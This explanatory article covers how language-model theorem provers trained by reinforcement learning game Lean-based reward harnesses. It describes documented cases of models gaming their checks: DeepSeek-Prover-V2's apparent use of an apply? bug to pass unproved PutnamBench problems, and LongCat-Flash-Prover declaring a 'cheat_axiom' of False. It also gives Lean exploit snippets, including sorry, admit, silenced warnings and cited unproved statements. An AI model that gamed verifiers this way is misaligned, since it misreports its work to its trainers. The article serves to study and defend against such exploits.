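# Exploits of Proof Assistants in Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving

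## How a proof assistant turns a proof into a reward

Mathematicians and engineers use proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, to write statements and proofs in a formal language and check the proofs mechanically. AI researchers now train language models to write such proofs, often by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model, called the policy, attempts to prove a formal proposition, called the statement. The proof assistant accepts or rejects the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make accepted attempts more likely.

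This reward is appealing partly because it comes from checking the proof against a logic, not from a grader that a fluent but wrong argument might fool. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) calls formal verification "immune to spurious solutions". Lean's developers are more cautious. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they distinguish honest proof attempts from "malicious" ones, which aim to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut".

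The two views can be reconciled. A correct checker rejects invalid proofs of the statement it is given, but the reward in training depends on more than the checker, so a model can sometimes receive it without proving what its trainers intended.

### One theorem, from text to reward

Here is a complete Lean theorem, cut down from an example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's online textbook.

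```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the statement that "p and q" holds, given propositions `p` and `q`, a proof `hp` of `p`, and a proof `hq` of `q`. The proof follows `by`, and the policy writes it during training.

Lean first parses the text and then passes it to the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what a user writes into complete terms of Lean's underlying logic. The three indented lines are tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically, and the elaborator runs them in order. At the start there is one goal, `p ∧ q`. The tactic `apply And.intro` replaces it with two goals, `p` and `q`. Then `exact hp` closes the first, and `exact hq` closes the second. No goals remain, and the elaborator has assembled this term:

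```lean
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has that type. For example, a proof that P → Q → P ∧ Q holds for all propositions P and Q is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the proofs as a pair.

The kernel, a small program, does that check by comparing the finished term with the statement under the rules of the logic. It contains no tactics and examines only the term that a tactic produces. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a faulty tactic should cause nothing worse than a confusing error message. If the term passes, Lean adds `both` to the environment, the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that it has accepted so far, and later proofs may use `both`.

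If the policy had written `exact hq` on the second line of the proof, offering a proof of `q` where the goal was `p`, the elaborator would have recorded an error. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes a message log that collects errors, warnings and other output as Lean works through a file. This log is usually what matters for training.

The harness is the software around the proof assistant. It combines the policy's proof with the statement, submits the file to Lean, reads the output and assigns the reward. He and colleagues connected their training code to the Lean REPL, a program that takes Lean text and returns Lean's messages, and gave a reward of 1 for a successful proof and 0 for anything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained *Leanabell-Prover*, a prover from the company Kuaishou, with a negative reward for errors and timeouts, and ignored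 warnings as long as verification succeeded. AXLE's *verify proof* describes a service that compares the declarations in two files, the official statement with a gap where the proof belongs and the candidate proof.

We call a proof accepted if the harness rewards it. A simple harness infers the kernel's verdict from the proof assistant's messages, and this inference can be wrong. Lean's `sorry` command closes any goal without proving it but produces only a warning, so a harness that checks only for errors would reward a proof that uses it. A harness that checks only whether the theorem's name is in the environment could also reward a failed proof, because Lean can fill the gap with an axiom and continue with the rest of the file.

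A Lean file is also a program that runs while Lean reads it. Users can define new syntax and tactics partway through a file, and Lean's developers warn that tactics and similar code can perform arbitrary actions on the machine. The file can therefore alter some of the software that the harness uses to judge it.

### How the policy learns from the verdict

Zhang and colleagues divide provers into two families. In step-by-step generation, the model proposes one tactic, Lean runs it and returns the remaining goals, and the model proposes the next, often while searching over many branches. In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof before Lean checks it. This makes the compute needed for each attempt predictable, but the model gets no intermediate feedback. It also lets the model add extra definitions, options or axioms to the file unless the harness forbids it. Some recent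 systems fall between the two families. The prover in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) can submit a draft in the middle of its reasoning, read Lean's error messages and revise. This helps it repair real mistakes, but would also help it find out what the checker lets through.

The older and simpler training method is expert iteration. Trainers sample many attempts on a large pool of statements, keep the accepted ones, fine-tune the model on them as though an expert had written them, and repeat with the improved model. Zhang and colleagues built part of their training data similarly, sampling proofs from two existing provers and keeping those that Lean verified. In this method, an exploit does harm by entering the training set, where it is treated the same as a real proof. For a hard statement, it may be the only example in the set. Exploits can also spread from one model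 to another when trainers publish their data or use another team's prover to generate it.

Many newer provers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the model DeepSeekMath. For each statement the policy writes a group of $G$ attempts, and the harness assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then gives attempt $i$ an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

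$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. An attempt that did better than its group has a positive advantage, and one that did worse has a negative one. Earlier methods used a second network, the critic, to predict how well the policy ought to do; GRPO uses the group's own average. The policy is then updated to increase

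$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clipping removes any further gain from raising a good attempt's probability by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in one round, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Since the verdict covers the proof as a whole, every word of an accepted attempt shares in the credit, including the one line that secured acceptance.

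### Why a rare exploit can spread

Take a group of 32 attempts, the size that both He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used, on a statement that the policy cannot prove. Thirty-one attempts fail. One happens on an exploit, and the harness accepts it. The mean reward is 1/32, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{32}\cdot\tfrac{31}{32}} = \frac{\sqrt{31}}{32} \approx 0.174.$$

The accepted attempt therefore has an advantage of $(31/32)\,/\,(\sqrt{31}/32) = \sqrt{31}$, about 5.6, and each rejected attempt has $-1/\sqrt{31}$, about −0.18. In general, if the proof assistant accepts $k$ of $G$ attempts, each accepted attempt gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each rejected one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$.

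| Accepted attempts out of 32 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

An exploit therefore gains most on statements where genuine attempts fail. On an easy statement, where half of the attempts succeed anyway, it gains no more than a real proof does. When a statement has so far produced no accepted proofs, and therefore no training signal, the first exploit gets the largest advantage that a positive verdict can bring. A real proof of a hard theorem tends to be specific to that theorem, but the same exploit may work on thousands of statements, so groups of attempts at mathematically unrelated statements all push the policy in the same direction.

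The figure of 5.6 assumes that the reward takes only two values and that the standard deviation is the population version. The choice of the two values doesn't matter, because shifting or rescaling them cancels out, but a further reward that varied between attempts would change the result. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 31 instead of 32, gives advantages of 5.48 and −0.177. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO's clipped objective, includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero; a constant of 0.0001 would lower the figure by less than a tenth of a percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies advantages when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. Without the division, the one accepted attempt would get 0.97 and the others −0.03 each, which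 are smaller advantages in the same 31 to 1 ratio.

He and colleagues trained on 9,600 statements, of which their starting model solved 7,707 when given 32 attempts at each. They report no such exploit, but suppose, for a sense of scale, that this model had also produced a universally applicable exploit once in every thousand attempts. A group of 32 attempts would then have about a 3% chance of containing at least one exploit, so roughly 60 of the 1,893 unsolved statements would produce such a group in a single pass through the data. If each rewarded update raised the exploit's overall frequency by 20%, roughly the most that clipping allows, about 34 updates would take it from one attempt in a thousand to one in two.

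The same paper provides the best evidence against assuming that every rare exploit spreads in real training. He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems, ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the starting model, and counted how often GRPO had made an accepted attempt more likely. It usually did so for accepted proofs that were already probable, and almost never for the rarest ones. The researchers call this rank bias and suspect that the optimizer causes it, since nothing in GRPO's objective favors probable proofs. The same bias could make a rare exploit die out.

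It is less clear how much reassurance this offers. Attempts are ranked by the probability of their whole text, so an exploit of a few short lines might rank fairly high even if the policy seldom tries it. The remedies for rank bias would also help rare exploits that got past the harness, because they apply to any accepted proof, sound or not. He et al. reduced the reward of the most probable accepted attempts by up to about a quarter, so that rarer ones gained by comparison. Together with a stronger drift penalty and a second optimization step per batch, this raised the number of training problems solved in one pass from 7,860 to 8,065.

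Common ways of choosing training data may not screen out exploits either. To get problems of medium difficulty, Zhang and colleagues trained on statements for which between 2 and 16 of 32 trial attempts had passed, and Ji and colleagues on statements with a pass rate between 1/8 and 1/2. But these filters count accepted attempts, so a statement that passes a few times only through an exploit looks the same as a hard theorem that the policy is starting to prove. Ji and colleagues also used a training method that keeps only groups with both accepted and rejected attempts, which would include a group whose only accepted attempt is an exploit.

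### When the reward means what it should

A reward of 1 shows that the policy has proved the intended result only if five conditions hold.

1. The statement matches the problem. Lean can establish that a theorem has a valid proof, but whether the theorem expresses the mathematics that someone had in mind is a separate question, and no kernel answers it. Most training statements are machine translations of informal problems, and some of them do not say what was meant. The difficulty grows when trainers also reward a model for writing statements that can be proved.

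2. The theorem that Lean accepts is that statement. A policy with control over the file may prove something easier under the same name, or leave the wording intact and change the meaning of a symbol in it. LongCat-Flash-Prover is the main case of a model changing the statement or its surroundings.

3. The proof uses only permitted axioms, meaning propositions that Lean takes as true without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three, named `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Placeholders such as `sorry` bring in another, and a policy can declare axioms of its own. The tactic `native_decide` adds one too, in order to trust the result of compiled code.

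4. The kernel is correct. A soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false proposition, would defeat every check that relies on the kernel alone.

5. The harness reports the verdict faithfully. It has to submit the right file, interpret the messages correctly and notice when Lean has reported a theorem as proved that never reached the kernel, as happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

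An exploit is an accepted proof that breaks at least one of these conditions. The model need not intend anything or even behave oddly. For example, a flawless proof of a badly translated statement is an exploit, because the training algorithm will reinforce the attempt although the original problem remains unsolved. Determining whether a policy also seeks out such openings requires examining its behavior in training.

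The conditions also determine the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be a real one. Its size depends on how the harness checks proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, someone who exports a finished proof and checks it separately must trust the kernel, operating system and hardware, while someone who does not export it must also trust the elaborator, the parser and other parts of Lean. A harness that reads messages from an ordinary Lean session relies on all of these, as well as its own code. Training teams have shrunk the trusted base by running further checks on accepted proofs. The same five conditions apply to Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, but their trusted bases include different components.

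Evidence that one of the conditions has failed can come from a training run, a benchmark or a deliberate search for bugs, and each source supports a different conclusion. If a policy learned an exploit during training, ordinary optimization was enough to find it. A faulty benchmark statement shows only that a false reward was available, and perhaps no policy ever received it. A kernel bug that an expert found after weeks of looking proves that the trusted base was unsound, but not that a model in training would have found the bug.

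## Placeholders and added axioms

Mathematicians use `sorry`, the command that closes any goal without a proof, to lay out a long proof before filling in the parts. `admit` is another name for the same tactic, and Isabelle has a `sorry` command too. This theorem is false, and Lean adds it to the environment all the same:

```lean
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

The command uses an axiom called `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that this axiom supplies a term of any type, and so a proof of any proposition, including `2 = 5`. The elaborator puts `sorryAx` in the gap, and the kernel confirms that the resulting term has the type the statement requires. The kernel is correct to accept it, because it checks that a proof follows from the axioms in the environment, and any proposition follows from `sorryAx`.

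When a Lean proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, Lean gives only a warning, "declaration uses 'sorry'", so a harness that checks only for errors gives full reward to a proof consisting of just that word. Ignoring warnings, as Zhang and colleagues did, is safe only if the harness excludes placeholders in some other way.

### What the usual checks miss

The simplest defence is to search the policy's submission for `sorry`. This misses `admit` unless the trainers also ban that word, and it rejects a sound proof that contains a comment like "sorry for the long case split". It also doesn't check the files that the submission imports.

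Checking Lean's warnings also detects `admit`, which triggers the same warning as `sorry`. But Lean attaches the warning to the declaration that contains the placeholder, not to later declarations that depend on it.

```lean
theorem helper : 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem target : 2 = 5 := by
  exact helper
```

Lean warns about `helper` but not about `target`, whose proof contains only the name `helper`. A harness that reads just the messages for the target theorem would accept the proof. People can make the same mistake in an editor because, according to the Lean Language Reference, the blue check marks that signal a finished proof appear even when a theorem's dependencies contain `sorry`.

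Rejecting any file that produces the warning would catch this example, but not a version with `helper` in an imported file. Lean compiled that file earlier and issued the warning then, so the harness sees a clean log. A policy can also silence the warning from inside its own file with `#guard_msgs`, a command for testing Lean's messages:

```lean
#guard_msgs(error, drop warning) in
theorem helper : 2 = 5 := by
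  sorry
```

The command `#print axioms target` is much harder to get around. It lists every axiom the finished proof depends on, including those used through other theorems and imported files. For `target`, it reports `sorryAx` wherever the placeholder is, even if no one saw a warning. It also exposes proofs that Lean left incomplete after an error, because Lean fills those gaps with the same axiom.

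`#print axioms` is ordinary Lean code and not part of the kernel, so Rute (2025), a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, argued that a serious checker should not rely on it. An earlier forum thread, *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, gives an example. In it, Wieser (2025) asked whether a program that replays compiled proofs through the kernel could also forbid non-standard axioms. Another user pointed to SafeVerify, a tool that already did so. Thomas Zhu replied that SafeVerify collected axioms with a Lean function that had returned an empty list in a case where `sorry` went unreported. Nobody in the thread established whether the fault lay in that function.

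The Lean Language Reference for version 4.29.0 warned that `#print axioms` did not work inside a module, a newer kind of Lean file, and told users to import the module into an ordinary file and run the command there. Lean files can also define new syntax, so if a harness appends the command to the policy's own file, the policy may have changed what the command does. It is safer to load the compiled file into a separate program and trace the axioms there.

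### An axiom of False

A policy doesn't need `sorry` to assume what it should prove. The Lean Language Reference gives this example:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The first line declares an axiom that proves `False`, the proposition that has no proof. Lean allows this because it requires only that an axiom's type be a type. Any proposition follows from `False`, so the second line uses `elim` to prove `2 = 5`. With a different statement, the same two lines would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean produces no error and, this time, no warning.

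| Hole | Search for `sorry` | Warnings on the target theorem | Any warning in the file | `#print axioms` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the proof | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| `admit` in the proof | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| `sorry` in a helper lemma | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| The same, with the warning silenced | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| `sorry` in an imported file | missed | missed | missed | caught |
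| Declared axiom of `False` | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The last column assumes that the harness knows what to do with the list, which is seldom empty even for an honest proof. Such a proof may use any of Lean's three ordinary axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a type has at least one element, it yields an element. Lean's classical reasoning, including the rule that every proposition is either true or false, rests on it.
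- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two elements, they become equal in the quotient, the type formed by identifying related elements.

A harness could reject proofs that use axioms known to be bad (a blacklist) or accept only proofs whose axioms are known to be good (a whitelist). A blacklist containing `sorryAx` stops placeholders but not added axioms such as `false_is_true`, which a policy can give any name. Lean's own axioms also change. The axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` used to mark proofs that trusted compiled code, but since version 4.29.0 `native_decide` has introduced a separate axiom for each computation, and a blacklist containing only the old name would miss these.

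A harness also cannot safely accept an unfamiliar axiom just because it looks harmless. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and an inconsistent one can look reasonable. The Lean Language Reference describes one such axiom, about functions from lists to lists that work for every element type. If `f` is such a function and `g` changes single elements, the axiom states that applying `g` to every element and then applying `f` gives the same result as applying `f` first and then `g` to every element. This is true of reversing a list or dropping its first element.

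With classical reasoning, however, one can define an `f` that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Let `g` send everything to 42, and start with a list of one element that isn't a number. Applying `g` first produces [42], which `f` then empties. Applying `f` first changes nothing, and `g` then produces [42]. The axiom makes the empty list equal to [42], and `False` follows.

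A whitelist avoids having to judge such cases. The Lean Language Reference tells users to check that `#print axioms` reports nothing beyond the three axioms above. The tool comparator checks a candidate proof against a trusted statement, and a sample configuration for it on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the same three names under `permitted_axioms`. A whitelist should contain these exact names rather than every axiom called "standard", because the manual's list of seven standard axioms includes `sorryAx`.

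A whitelist rejects some valid work because axioms have legitimate uses, as Rute pointed out. Some problems in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained axioms. To keep such problems, a trainer has to permit extra axioms for each one, and the policy may then cite those too.

### When the problem file supplies the hole

In benchmarks and training sets, each unsolved statement usually ends with `sorry`. If the harness loads a whole file of these statements, the earlier ones are already in the environment when the policy works on a later one.

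```lean
theorem problem_1 (a b : Nat) :
    (a + b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 + 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem problem_2 (n : Nat) :
    (n + 1) ^ 2 = n ^ 2 + 2 * n * 1 + 1 ^ 2 := by
  exact problem_1 n 1
```

The policy wrote only the last line, which contains no placeholder. The warning comes from `problem_1`, where the harness expects one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) warns that a prover trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this by citing the unproved statement, but it does not report a case of a prover doing so.

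They also write that `sorry` adds the statement to the environment "as an axiom", which is slightly inaccurate. Lean stores an ordinary theorem whose proof uses `sorryAx`. This matters in practice because `#print axioms problem_2` will list `sorryAx`, and a whitelist will reject the proof without needing any information about the problem file.

Real axioms in a problem file are more troublesome. Lean doesn't warn about them, and a harness that permits the dataset's own axioms also lets the policy cite them. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 199 axiom findings in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems. One axiom they quote is that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true, so it can't produce a contradiction, but a policy that cites it skips a step it should have proved.

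For unsolved statements, they recommend the command `proof_wanted` in place of `sorry`:

```lean
proof_wanted problem_1 (a b : Nat) :
    (a + b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 + 2 * a * b + b ^ 2
```

Lean checks that the statement is well formed and then discards it. The line `exact problem_1 n 1` now fails because the environment contains no theorem named `problem_1`. For statements that a dataset would otherwise declare as axioms, the same researchers suggest defining the proposition, which names the claim without asserting it.

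`proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide` and similar tactics only in the problem file, where Lean never constructs a proof term, so it protects less than has been suggested. The policy must eventually submit a real theorem with a proof, and there it can still use `native_decide`, write `sorry` or declare an axiom.

`proof_wanted` also fits poorly with tools that compare a submission with an official statement, because Lean discards the statement and there is nothing to compare the submission with. Comparator expects a named theorem in its trusted file, with `sorry` or any other proof, and AXLE's example ends the official statement in `sorry`. The command can't stand in for a missing definition either. Some problems ask for a numerical answer, which the solver supplies as a definition that the theorem mentions, and Lean can't read the theorem unless that definition exists in some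 form. A harness that loads one problem at a time and applies a whitelist doesn't need `proof_wanted`, but the command is still a sensible precaution for people who publish datasets and can't know what harness others will use.

### What prover pipelines filter

A ban on `sorry` can't cover everything a prover writes, because many provers plan with it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) trained a model to write sketches, which prove the main theorem from helper lemmas and leave the lemmas to be proved later. One sketch is for a 1969 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 divides the sum of the divisors of n. Two lemmas give the remainders of n on division by 3 and by 8. Two more conclude from those remainders that 3 and 8 each divide the sum. All four lemmas end in `sorry`, but the sketch fully proves the main theorem from them, so the prover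 only has to prove the lemmas, which are easier.

The team's verifier therefore returns FAIL for a file with errors, SORRY for one that compiles but contains unproved statements, and PASS for one with neither. A sketch has to get SORRY, and so does a newly translated statement, which the team tests with `sorry` in place of a proof. A finished proof has to get PASS, and the prompt for completing a sketch forbids `sorry` and `admit`. For the same purpose, AXLE has an option, `permitted_sorries`, that names the helper lemmas a candidate may leave unproved.

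Axioms also have a legitimate use in this pipeline. When LongCat-Flash-Prover works through a large tree of lemmas, the system presents already proved lemmas to it as axioms, omitting their proofs to save space. The prompt lets the model cite these axioms but not add its own. An axiom whitelist would reject sound work if applied to these intermediate files, so it should be applied at the end, after the proofs are restored.

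For a time the team had no effective check on axioms that the model added. The harness tested whether a proof compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model edit the rest of the file. When the team examined proofs from the model trained this way, they identified nine kinds of cheating. In one, the model had learned during training to declare an unproved assumption and derive the target from it. The team illustrates this with an axiom of `False` named `cheat_axiom`.

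*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not report how often the model used axioms, only combined figures for all nine kinds of exploit. On 1,024 training problems, 713 of the model's proofs passed the old checks but failed a new one that parses the whole file and compares it with the original problem. Placeholders are not among the nine kinds, as one would expect if the harness already withheld PASS from proofs containing them.

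For Kimina-Prover, the only evidence comes from finished solutions. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) ran their own checker, SafeVerify, on the solutions that Kimina-Prover's developers published for miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. It flagged 11 solutions, all for `native_decide`, and passed the rest, so it detected no placeholders or added axioms. Those solutions had already been filtered, though, so they don't show how often the model used either during training.

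A proposal in the same thread would produce such evidence by planting statements known to be false among the training problems and treating any accepted proof of one as a sign of an exploit. This suits placeholders and axioms of `False`, which prove false statements as easily as true ones. Rute objected that a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement, so the planted ones would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that discarding every model that proves a planted statement may select for models that avoid those statements and cheat elsewhere.

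## Theorems reported as proved that never reached the kernel

`#print axioms` can detect a placeholder or a declared axiom in a finished theorem. In one of the best-documented exploits by a trained prover, there was no finished theorem to inspect. The prover, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote proofs that made Lean abandon the theorem without printing an error or a warning about `sorry`, so DeepSeek's harness marked the proofs as successful.

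### The first claims

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presented two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each can write a proof directly or reason at length first. DeepSeek trained them partly by expert iteration and partly by GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward, and evaluated them on Lean 4.9.0.

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reported that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American undergraduate competition. It also reported that the small model, writing proofs directly, had solved 13 others, for a total of 62. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected. They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two library items about the sizes of sets, and that the large model did not. They discussed the pattern under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement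 Learning" and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

On 30 April, Jiang (2025) opened a discussion of the results, titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's forum. The next day another user, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both printed proofs relied on the `apply?` tactic and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it.

### A proof that skips the problem

One of the two proofs is for problem A4 from 2005. An n × n matrix contains only 1s and −1s, its rows are mutually orthogonal, and some a × b block inside it consists entirely of 1s. The task is to show that ab ≤ n. After a few lines that unpack the hypotheses, the model's argument comes down to this (the comments are added):

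```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]  -- to a cardinal and back
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat (n) := by apply?                       -- the entire problem
  _ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]                           -- back to a number
```

The keyword `calc` proves a relation through a chain of steps. A cardinal is the size of a set, finite or infinite, and `Cardinal.toNat` turns a finite cardinal into the matching natural number. The first and last steps are trivially true because they only convert a number to a cardinal and back. The model put `apply?` in the middle step, which is the original inequality with `Cardinal.toNat` written around each side.

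The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal. Without it, the claim is false. If every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, the block can be the whole matrix, so ab is 4 and n is 2. A correct proof adds up the a rows that pass through the block. Each row has squared length n, and the rows are orthogonal, so the sum has squared length an. But b of the sum's entries equal a, and they contribute a²b to the squared length. Hence a²b ≤ an, and ab ≤ n.

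### How the theorem disappeared

`apply?` helps people search the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal, and prints suggestions. If one of them finishes the goal, `apply?` uses it. Otherwise it closes the goal with a placeholder. Wieser explained in Jiang's thread that the placeholder spares users an "unsolved goals" error on a goal they are still working on.

When Lean finds an error partway through a proof, it logs the error, fills the gap with a placeholder called a synthetic `sorry`, and continues so that the user can see any other mistakes. Later lines that mention the faulty expression may then fail too, and their errors would make the original one hard to find. Lean therefore suppresses errors about terms that contain a synthetic `sorry`, since the original error should already have been logged. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` caused the problem by inserting a synthetic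 `sorry` without logging an error.

This alone would not have got past a harness that checks for warnings. Lean issues the "declaration uses 'sorry'" warning when it is about to pass a finished theorem to the kernel, and Pietro Monticone confirmed in the thread that a bare `example : False := by apply?` triggers it in Lean 4.9.0. The warning is skipped only if something goes wrong after `apply?` but before that point, and `Cardinal.toNat` caused such a failure.

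Every type in Lean has a type. The type of natural numbers belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and `Type 1` belongs to `Type 2`, without end. A single type containing all types would lead to a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox. A type's position in this hierarchy is its universe level. Many library definitions work at any level, and Lean usually infers the right one from context. Each level has its own cardinals, including its own copy of the finite ones. When the model wrote `Cardinal.toNat (n)`, nothing in the file determined which copy to use, because the result is the same natural number either way. Lean treats such an undetermined level as an error.

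The Putnam proof then went through Lean as follows:

1. `apply?` closed the middle step with a synthetic `sorry` and logged nothing but suggestions.
2. The remaining tactics ran, and Lean found the unsettled universe level.
3. Lean stopped there. It did not pass the theorem to the kernel, so it also never issued the warning about `sorry`.
4. Lean suppressed the universe error, because the term contained a synthetic `sorry`.
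5. The harness saw neither an error nor a `sorry` warning and accepted the proof.

Thomas Zhu, who worked out most of this in the thread, reduced it to a few lines:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

`Type*` refers to a type at an unspecified universe level, so it has the same effect here as `Cardinal.toNat` had in the Putnam proof. Lean 4.9.0 prints no error for this file, but it doesn't add the theorem `f` to the environment. Another user, RexWang, found that Lean does report the universe error in a similar example when `apply?` is replaced with a plain `sorry`.

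Rute at first called this a soundness bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to bugs in the kernel, and the kernel had accepted nothing. He blamed the pipeline for never checking whether the kernel had accepted a proof.

Accounts differ on when the bug ended. RexWang and Zhu saw the silent failure only in Lean versions up to 4.12.0. When Kim Morrison tested a demonstration of the problem on 4.15.0, the theorem was in the environment, containing a `sorry` that an ordinary check could find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.0, the release in which Lean's developers changed the placeholder that `apply?` leaves behind.

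### Which checks noticed

Most routine checks on Lean 4.9.0 missed the fault. The Lean REPL, the editor and a full build of the file all reported no errors. Some participants first suspected that the hundreds of suggestions from `apply?` had pushed the warning past a limit on the number of messages. But Zhu ran the miniF2F proof in a fresh 4.9.0 project and found no warning in the output.

`#print axioms` caught the problem by reporting an error that the theorem did not exist, not by listing `sorryAx` as intended. A harness that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have missed this. A whitelist check therefore has to confirm that the command printed an axiom list for the target theorem before approving it.

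While investigating, Zhu found a second bug with the opposite effect. In Lean 4.19.0, a theorem whose proof mentions `Type*` and then uses `sorry` produces an error. Lean still records the theorem in one of its tables, but not in the kernel's environment. `#print axioms` finds the name in that table but traces dependencies in the kernel's environment, where the theorem is missing, so it reports that the theorem depends on no axioms. If another theorem cites it, the kernel rejects the citation as an unknown constant. Version 4.18.0 reports `sorryAx` correctly. There is no sign that DeepSeek's model exploited this bug, which appeared long after the Lean version it trained on. A harness needs to check both the messages and the axioms, because only the failed axiom query revealed the problem on 4.9.0, and only the error message did on 4.19.0.

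### How many results changed

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs: the two PutnamBench proofs in the appendix and one among DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F. The second PutnamBench proof is the least certain case. It restates its goal several times before using `apply?`, and nobody in the thread could run it as printed, possibly because typesetting had changed the indentation.

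Three is a minimum, because DeepSeek had not published its other PutnamBench proofs when the thread began. Zhu strongly suspected that the small model was using the same exploit every time it used `Cardinal.toNat`. DeepSeek later revised the paper. According to GasStationManager in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

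The 49 PutnamBench proofs from the large model held up better than the two in the appendix. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked all 49 with SafeVerify, and every one passed. He then compared the statements with the informal problems and found two that were much easier than they should have been. After correcting them, he put the score at 47. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, had written that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), but that was true only of the two in the appendix.

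| Result | First claim | Later finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two faulty statements |
| PutnamBench, extra problems from small model | 13 | Several invalid | `apply?` bug |
| miniF2F validation set, custom algebra problems | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | Probably the `apply?` proof |

The change from 49 to 47 therefore had nothing to do with `apply?`. The bug also did not affect the paper's main miniF2F score of 88.9%, which came from the test set. Of the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had published, only one contained `apply?`, and it was from the validation set. The rest passed SafeVerify, although one needed a machine with more memory.

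### Training or chance

None of the participants had DeepSeek's training logs, so the evidence that training produced the habit is indirect. Zhu at first doubted that the model had exploited anything specific to Lean, but later concluded that it had discovered the bug, because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue".

The small model's scores fit this. Reasoning before writing a proof raised its score with 1,024 attempts from 73.2% to 79.9% on miniF2F and from 24.7% to 29.6% on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems. On PutnamBench, reasoning seemed to hurt. The model solved 11 problems when it reasoned first and 23 when it wrote proofs directly, which was more than the large model's 16. An exploit that the model used mostly when writing directly would explain the reversal.

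The timing also suggests that the use of `apply?` came from training. Huajian Xin, who led work on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that its harness had also relied on warning messages, but that he had not seen `apply?` in its proofs. Its use therefore seems to have arisen between the two versions.

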